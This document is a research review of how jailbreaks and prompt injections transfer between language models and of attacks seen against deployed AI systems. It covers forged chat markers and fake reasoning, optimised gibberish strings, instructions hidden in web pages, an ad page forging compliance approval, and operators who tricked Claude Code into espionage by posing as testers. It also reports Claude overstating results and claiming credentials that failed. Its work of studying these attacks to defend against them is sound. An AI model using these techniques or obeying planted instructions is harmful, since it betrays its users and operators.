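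A forged format imitates the markers that chat software puts around each part of a conversation, or the typical style of the text between them. For example, an attacker may write a passage in the style of the model's private reasoning, in which the model seems to have already decided to do what the attacker wants.

A fake end-of-message marker is closer to a forged letterhead than to either con artistry or a small perturbation, because the attacker copies a sign that usually goes with authority, though not one that people use. A con artist's victim believes a false claim, but the marker claims nothing that a person could believe, and most people would not know what it was. It also differs from the change to the panda picture, since anyone can see the marker and it has a definite function that the model learned in training. Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking by the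 style of the text helps explain why the attack works.

Forged formats also transferred best. When the organisers reran the successful attacks, the three strategies with the highest transfer rates, each around 30%, were fake markers, fake conversation turns, and text written to look like a tool command. Fake reasoning had a slightly lower rate, at 27%. The organisers warn that attacks on weaker models dominate this set. But fake markers were also among the three most successful strategies against both the GPT and the Claude models, although companies use different markers. The models may be responding more to the general look of a marker than to an exact copy.

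### Gibberish that did transfer

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, present the best evidence that a gibberish string made for some models can work on others. They studied jailbreaks, not injections. GCG is hard to run on several companies' models at once because each company splits text into tokens differently. Nurlanov and colleagues instead changed tokens at random and used the models' output probabilities to decide which changes to keep, so they could fit one string to several open models together. They then sent the strings to commercial models and compared the results with GCG strings and with TAP messages prepared on GPT-4 Turbo.

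| Target | Strings fitted to several open models | GCG strings | TAP messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9% | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.2% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.0% | 19.5% | not applicable |

Both kinds of attack transferred here, and the gibberish did better than the readable messages on the two models where they can be compared. This directly contradicts the prediction.

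The result has important limits, though. The targets are several generations old. The researchers could try up to 20 strings for each harmful request, which gave them more chances to succeed than a single message would. The percentages for their own strings all fit a test of 41 requests, so 22.0% would be nine successes. The figures in the first column come from different mixtures of source models, and a real attacker would not know beforehand which mixture to choose. The mixture that did best on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, or five requests.

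Strings transferred better when they were made on a variety of models. Those made on a single model succeeded against Gemini between 4.9% and 31.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the best mixture of three. The researchers who altered pictures to mislead people who saw them briefly also fitted each picture to ten networks. Strings of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model used to make them, but strings of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better, probably because a long string can exploit the quirks of one model more.

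The search began with random tokens, but Nurlanov and colleagues found recognisable fragments in the strings it produced, including hints of role-play, pieces of computer code, and phrases that seem to cancel earlier instructions. Disruptive formatting and attempts to change the instructions were the most common. If these fragments help the attacks succeed, attacks found by token-level search may transfer partly because the search rediscovers tactics that people use. That is uncertain, because readers can find meaning in many random strings, and sorting strings by appearance does not show which parts make an attack succeed.

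### Readable attacks can also fit one model too closely

A readable message can depend on one model's peculiarities, just as a string can. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a GCG string with a readable jailbreak that another language model had written and revised until it worked on the target. Both attacks worked on the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 but failed on the 13-billion-weight version.

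To see why, the researchers in effect asked each model what the request's intent was, then removed parts of the text and measured how much its answer changed. On the smaller model, the gibberish accounted for 63% of the total effect, which left little for words such as "bomb". On the larger model, it accounted for 35%. For the attack that used readable text, the share fell from 67% on the smaller model to 43% on the larger one. In both cases the larger model gave more weight to the harmful words and refused.

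Lin and colleagues conclude that both attacks overfit, meaning they depend too closely on the model used to make them. They also tested this by reordering the added text. On the smaller model, the gibberish's share fell from 63% to 40% when its two halves were swapped, and the readable text's share fell from 67% to 49% when its opening and closing passages were swapped. The second drop is weaker evidence of overfitting, because moving the end of a story to the beginning would make it less effective for a human reader too. Both drops come from a single illustrative request. Overfitting may still explain why Hofer and colleagues found that messages revised against GPT-5 failed on the unfamiliar travel tasks.

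### Predicting transfer from harmless questions

Researchers could predict whether the French drop trick would work on a monkey by examining its thumbs. Likewise, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that how similarly two language models process harmless questions helps to predict whether the same jailbreaks will work on both.

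The researchers used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights. They sent each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten answers to each prompt. Another model scored every answer from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (harmful and helpful). A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the jailbreak counts as a success if any of those scores is at least 0.5.

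To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each, a long row of numbers. For each prompt they listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest. Two models are similar to the extent that their lists agree:

similarity = neighbour pairs that both models list ÷ neighbour pairs that either model lists.

If the two lists of 100 prompts typically share 50, they contain 150 different prompts in total, so the similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33. The measure depends only on which prompts each model represents as similar, not on how the model arranges its numbers.

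When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it succeeded on the other. Less similar pairs varied widely, and some still shared jailbreaks, so a low similarity score does not guarantee that a model is safe from the other's jailbreaks. Similarity and shared jailbreaks were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights.

Similar models might share jailbreaks for some other reason, such as having copied the same safety training. To check, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by training one to imitate another company's model, using the other model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the typical number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to about 59 out of 100. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator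 then worked better on the model it had imitated.

This is the strongest evidence that similarity causes transfer, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. It also matters for security, because an attacker might use a public chatbot's harmless answers to build a better practice target without ever asking the chatbot for anything suspicious. However, all the targets were open models, so the experiment does not show how well the technique would work against a much larger commercial model. Angell and colleagues recommend protecting models with separate filters, which a company can change without retraining the model.

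These findings fit the other experiments fairly well. GCG strings transferred within the Qwen family, whose members are probably similar in this sense. Attack strength can explain why attacks on Opus 4.5 worked on weaker models while attacks on weaker models failed on Opus 4.5, because an attack has to be strong to beat Opus 4.5. Similarity alone can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions.

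### Why altered pictures often fail to transfer

Researchers have known for over a decade that a picture altered to make one image classifier misclassify it often has the same effect on others. So it was a surprise when two teams reported in 2024 that picture-based jailbreaks barely transferred between language models that accept images. One team had optimized its pictures against eight models at once and still found little effect on others. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to explain the difference in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). Schaeffer had led one of the 2024 studies.

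An attack can change the data, such as a picture's pixels or the words of a message, or it can change the numbers a model uses internally to represent that data. Two models trained on similar material learn to give similar outputs for the same input, so a change to the input tends to affect both. But each may represent the input differently, so a change to one model's internal numbers may not work on the other.

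An attack that changes a model's internal numbers can fail on a second model even if the two give the same answer to every input. Suppose one model turns an input into two numbers, (5, 2), and uses the first as its score. A second model stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (2, 5), and uses the second as its score. Both scores are 5, and because the models give the same answer to every input, any change to the input affects their scores equally. But if an attacker who has studied the first model subtracts 6 from its first stored number, its score falls to −1. The same subtraction in the second model gives (−4, 5), and its score is still 5.

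In general, write the first model's score as w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its row of stored numbers and w its weights. Let the second model store a transformed version of the same numbers, with a matrix Q describing the transformation, and adjust its weights so that its scores stay the same. A change δ to the stored numbers then does equal harm to both models only if

w·(Qδ) = w·δ,

which an arbitrary Q will almost never satisfy. If Q is a random rotation or reflection and each model stores H numbers, the attack that is best against the first model does, on average, a fraction of about √(2/(πH)) as much to the second. For H = 4,096 that is about 1.2%, and it is as likely to push the score in the wrong direction as in the right one.

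To test this on real models, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, with different random starting points. Attacks that changed an image's pixels transferred well between the classifiers, but attacks that changed a classifier's internal numbers mostly did not. Similarly, jailbreaks that fed rows of numbers directly into a language model in place of words failed on other models. These jailbreaks did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in some later training, because those versions still stored information in nearly the same way.

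Gupta and colleagues used a search to fit strings to two models that could process both pictures and text, then tried the strings, without pictures, on 14 other models. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, with signs of better transfer to models built on the same language model. These results count against the claim that machine-made strings don't transfer. Strings fitted to particular models can work on others, as long as they consist of text that every model reads.

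The argument is weak on pictures, because pixels are shared data, just as words are, and attacks that alter pixels transfer between classifiers. Gupta and colleagues reply that in the models they studied, a converter turns information from the picture into numbers for the language model, and that after this step no two models represented the same pictures in similar ways. Attacks did transfer when they altered the converter's output instead of the picture. They acknowledge that their mathematical model is much simpler than real networks, and that they did not examine models that process pictures and text together from the start.

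If the explanation is right, an altered picture should transfer better between models when the change affects what the picture seems to show. Two models that both describe photographs accurately have to agree on what a photograph shows, even if they store that content differently, but they may respond differently to a faint pattern. The prediction that meaning transfers therefore looks sounder for pictures than for text. For the same reason, the computer-use agents that researchers have misled with altered screenshots may be safer when the attacker has no access to the model or a close relative of it.

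That protection may not last. Some researchers argue that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, and Gupta and colleagues point out that this would make attacks on those representations transfer more easily. Hofer and colleagues leave open whether their strings will still fail on the leading commercial models once open models catch up. An attacker without access to a strong model's weights can already write plain-language messages and test them on the model itself, which is how TAP and the competition's participants beat GPT-5.

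## What attackers use against deployed AI systems

Researchers and competition participants report which attacks on AI models worked. It is harder to find out what criminals and pranksters do to deployed systems, because they don't publish their methods. Most of the evidence comes from scans of the open web and from companies that have investigated misuse of their own products.

### Instructions planted in web pages

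Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most detailed count of prompt injections on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions. They then inspected the matches, since many matching pages are tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. Two search engines that index machines connected to the internet supplied more examples, bringing the total to 15,387.

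The people who wrote these injections hid at least 87% of them from human readers. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends with the page. Another 2,703 were in the body of the page but invisible, for example because the letters nearly matched the colour of the background. The researchers could confirm only 236 of the injections, or 1.5%, as visible to people. The rest had disappeared, or were on pages that would not load, when the researchers checked in January 2026.

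Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections bluntly told the model to drop its task and do something else, and that 43% reinforced the order with jailbreak-style language. Story-like tactics were much less common. Their counts imply that at most 4% used role-play and at most 23% claimed some authority to pressure the model.

The search method explains part of this result. It would have missed any planted message that told a convincing story without using one of the 3,963 phrases, and OpenAI's email about a company restructuring shows that such messages exist. Khodayari and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound on explicit injections written as text.

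They also sorted the injections by purpose. The numbers in the table add up to more than 15,387 because one injection can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Sites | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | No copying of personal details or copyrighted text |
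| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale word in a form or reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | A new task with no obvious aim |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, a citation or a good review |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | The system's hidden instructions or other secrets |

Site operators placed 78% of the injections themselves, and the most common targets were programs that copy web pages in bulk. An operator who hides a demand for random numbers on her own site to annoy companies that copy it is not trying to defraud anyone. For research meant to protect a person whose agent reads her email, the smallest category in the table is the most relevant.

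These injections rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Commercial models with unpublished weights did so in 5 of 800 runs. Small open models given only a page's plain text were the most vulnerable, at 8%. Plain text doesn't show that the instruction came from a comment or an invisible element, so the instruction looks like an ordinary part of the page. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

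### A rising number of mostly crude attempts

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for well-known phrases in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each of which holds two to three billion pages. Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. The number of malicious cases, meaning attempts to steal data or destroy files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a figure that has been widely repeated.

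Google doesn't give the number of cases behind the 32% rise, which could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't count how many of the injections were hidden orders and how many were persuasive stories, so the best available figures on that are from Khodayari and colleagues.

Most of Google's examples are harmless, such as pranks that change an assistant's tone and requests to add context to a summary. Some site owners try to promote their businesses, and one lures AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and at least one was a site author's experiment. It also found commands to delete a user's files, but considered them unlikely to succeed. It did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. One longer promotional injection seemed to come from automated marketing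 software, which suggests that some businesses no longer write these texts by hand.

The archive excludes most social media, where people have also seen injections. A scan of public pages can't cover private email, which an attacker would use to reach a particular user's agent.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes a different sample, drawn from the company's own monitoring of the web. It classes 85.2% of the injections as social engineering. This is largely consistent with the finding that 99% are direct orders, because the two teams use different names for much the same thing. Unit 42 applied the label to an order to print the word "cabbage" five million times and to a bare instruction to delete a database, neither of which gives the model any reason to comply. The 85.2% is therefore not a measure of how many injections use confidence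 tricks.

The teams disagree more seriously about how often attackers hide injections. Unit 42 found 37.8% of injections in visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm 1.5%. Some of Unit 42's visible cases were in small print at the foot of a page, where few people look. The samples also differ, because just over half of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' larger sample were in server headers, which visitors don't see.

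According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought identical templates on several sites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also saw a lot of copying, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found and one template appearing on 1,018 sites. Copying does not prove coordination, because people also copy jokes and website settings from each other.

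We can learn little from these scans about how attackers respond to better models. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up year-old copies of the pages in their sample, 66% already contained an injection. Much of what a scan finds in late 2025 therefore dates from 2024 or earlier, and the people who wrote it have little reason to update it. The scans can be consistent with OpenAI's report that attackers are moving from plain commands to social engineering, because that report concerns the most effective attacks, which may be a tiny share of all attempts.

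### A false advertisement and a false security firm

Cases that investigators have examined closely look more like fraud. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a web page that advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 hidden injections aimed at any AI system that checks advertisements, with instructions to approve the advert and claims that a compliance team had already validated it.

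The seller's page thus deceived shoppers with the discount and the ad checker with a forged approval. The seller delivered the approval in many ways, including transparent text, several languages and encoded passages, and labelled each method in the page's code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack got past a real ad checker. Other pages in its collection tried to get agents to buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a payment account.

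In the best-known case, the attackers deceived the model they were using. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

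Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the operators had to get around that training. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Their software also split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic calls this social engineering of the model.

The story suited the work because real security firms break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The operators also relied mainly on standard open-source testing tools. In the terms of the forged-request example, the claim about a security firm raised Claude's starting odds that the work was honest, and dividing up the jobs withheld evidence that would have lowered them. A fraudster could similarly hide a fraudulent transfer by asking each of five clerks for one innocent-looking part of it.

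Anthropic's account is the only source for these details, and it doesn't include the conversations. It shows that a false role was part of a successful attack, but not how much the role contributed compared with the division of the work. During the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords or keys that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

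### Small perturbations outside the laboratory

None of these scans or cases includes an attack on a deployed agent using an altered image or sound of the kind researchers have used against agents in the laboratory. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. Khodayari and colleagues searched text and say their method would miss injections in images, and Google's search also began with phrases. An altered picture contains no phrase to search for, and a person looking at it would probably notice nothing wrong.

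The nearest equivalent is on the page selling glasses, where the seller replaced some letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets and put invisible characters between others. A person still sees normal words, just as they still see a panda in the altered image. But these changes are meant to get past a simple filter that searches for forbidden phrases. The language model behind the filter still has to understand the message, so the attack on the model depends on what the message means. The seller also didn't need a computer search to find the changes, because anyone can look up which letters resemble each other.

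### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Web scans mostly show low-effort attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied high-effort ones in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objected that developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated search. A real attacker would study the defence and change the attack until it worked.

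They attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. All their methods repeat the same cycle, in which an attacker proposes some attacks, scores them, selects the best and uses what it has learned to propose more. They used four kinds of attacker:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to estimate which changes of token would help.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that score well.
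- In search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attacks without any change to its own weights.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original developers had usually reported rates near zero. Two of the defences were designed to stop injection. Spotlighting marks untrusted material to distinguish it from the model's instructions, and the other defence repeats the user's request after that material. Fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the competition also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on the repeated request.

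Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods "still unreliable" on text and generally recommend the other three. A token, unlike a pixel, can't change slightly, so the attacker has to calculate a direction in the model's continuous internal representation and then choose a real token, which may have a different effect from the one calculated. Small changes in wording can also shift a model's behaviour sharply and unpredictably. The search also takes many queries. GCG, the token-level search that Hofer and colleagues adapted, uses 256,000 (500 rounds of 512) to produce a string of 20 tokens.

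An unreliable attack can still work well against some defences. Against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to block jailbreaks, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, so their results aren't a fair comparison of the four methods. They also deliberately gave the attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing power it would take.

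The printed examples of successful attacks are readable. One, found by search, presents the attacker's steps as an access policy that the agent must satisfy before finishing the user's task. Another, found by reinforcement learning, wraps a harmful request in the plot of a spy thriller. Nobody told the software to imitate a con artist, and its reward depended only on success. This supports the view that false contexts mislead language models effectively, but a few printed examples may not be typical, and a language model asked to write attacks will naturally write readable sentences.

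### Automated attackers built by defenders

OpenAI uses a similar method on its Atlas browser. The automated attacker that found the resignation-letter attack is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, the attacker can propose an injection while it is still reasoning and send it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the target agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and retries several times. An outsider would not normally have such a complete record of the target's reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should learn faster than one working from the agent's visible behaviour.

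OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because success may become clear only at the end of a long series of actions, and partly because the method resembles how human attackers adapt. ITPro, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that it continuously trains updated agents against its best attacker and prioritizes the attacks that currently succeed.

Google tests its systems with both readable and meaningless text. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a method that adds random tokens to an injection and keeps them if they raise the probability of success. It also describes two methods that search among ordinary sentences, one of which is an adapted version of TAP. A company that can see its model's probabilities has good reason to try random tokens, even if few outsiders can do the same.

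Automated search for attacks is also more common in academic research than on the open web. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks collected up to October 2025. Fourteen used optimisation, meaning an automated search for the best attack, and 23 used what the survey calls heuristics. Of those 23, 16 relied on handwritten templates.

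Optimised text can still be readable. Only 6 of the 14 papers used gradients, and the others used methods such as genetic search, which can work on readable sentences. Nine of the 37 papers assumed access to a model's internals. Wang and colleagues classify 27 attacks as invisible, but 11 of these count as invisible only because their wording has been optimised until it has no obvious meaning. Someone who opened the file would see the odd text immediately.

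The survey's figures describe what researchers publish, and a familiar instruction pasted into a web page can't justify a paper the way a new search algorithm can. Wang and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, that developers still test their defences mainly against handwritten templates. If so, a defence may look strong because its tests leave out more than a third of the methods in the literature.

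### Why the known cases may not be typical

Published cases include only the attacks that somebody noticed, and some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Hypothetically, if attackers sent 50 crude orders and 50 convincing stories, and defenders noticed 80% of the orders but only 10% of the stories, the record would contain 40 orders and 5 stories. About 89% of the known attacks would be crude, although only half of all attacks were. Anthropic says it eventually detected the espionage campaign because the activity was sustained. Someone who told the same lie once, for one small job, might have left nothing to investigate.

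Competitions have the opposite bias, since their participants are skilled and want to win. They also mainly test what a person can type. A participant can invent a false authority in a minute, but making an altered image requires software and a suitable model to practise on. The success of stories in these events is good evidence that stories work, but it tells us little about attacks that few participants had the means to try. Developers now use these events to test models before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a prompt-injection arena and a public bug bounty, both run by the security company Gray Swan, among the outside tests of its first openly published model. Developers are therefore likely to give the most attention and the earliest fixes to weaknesses that people can find by typing.

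The cost of an attack helps to explain why crude orders persist alongside elaborate fraud. If an attacker spends C on preparing an attack and c on each delivery, and each of n deliveries has a chance p of bringing in a gain V, the attack pays when

n × p × V > C + n × c.

Copying a known instruction into a web page costs almost nothing, so it can be worthwhile even if p is tiny. At the 0.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for commercial models, a page that 10,000 agents read would mislead about 60 of them. A story written for one company costs much more to prepare, and makes sense only when V is large, as it would be for a spy, or p is high. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication because AI agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

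Automation would lower C, but its effect on the mix of attacks depends on what attackers automate. The cheapest tool is a language model that writes and revises messages, since it needs no access to the target's weights. On current evidence, this would produce more tailored stories, in larger numbers than human fraudsters could write. If attackers could practise on open models that closely resemble their targets, token-level search and altered images would also become more attractive, altered images especially so against agents that work from screenshots. Web scans that look for phrases would then miss much of the change, and investigators would have to run suspicious pictures through a model to see how it responds.
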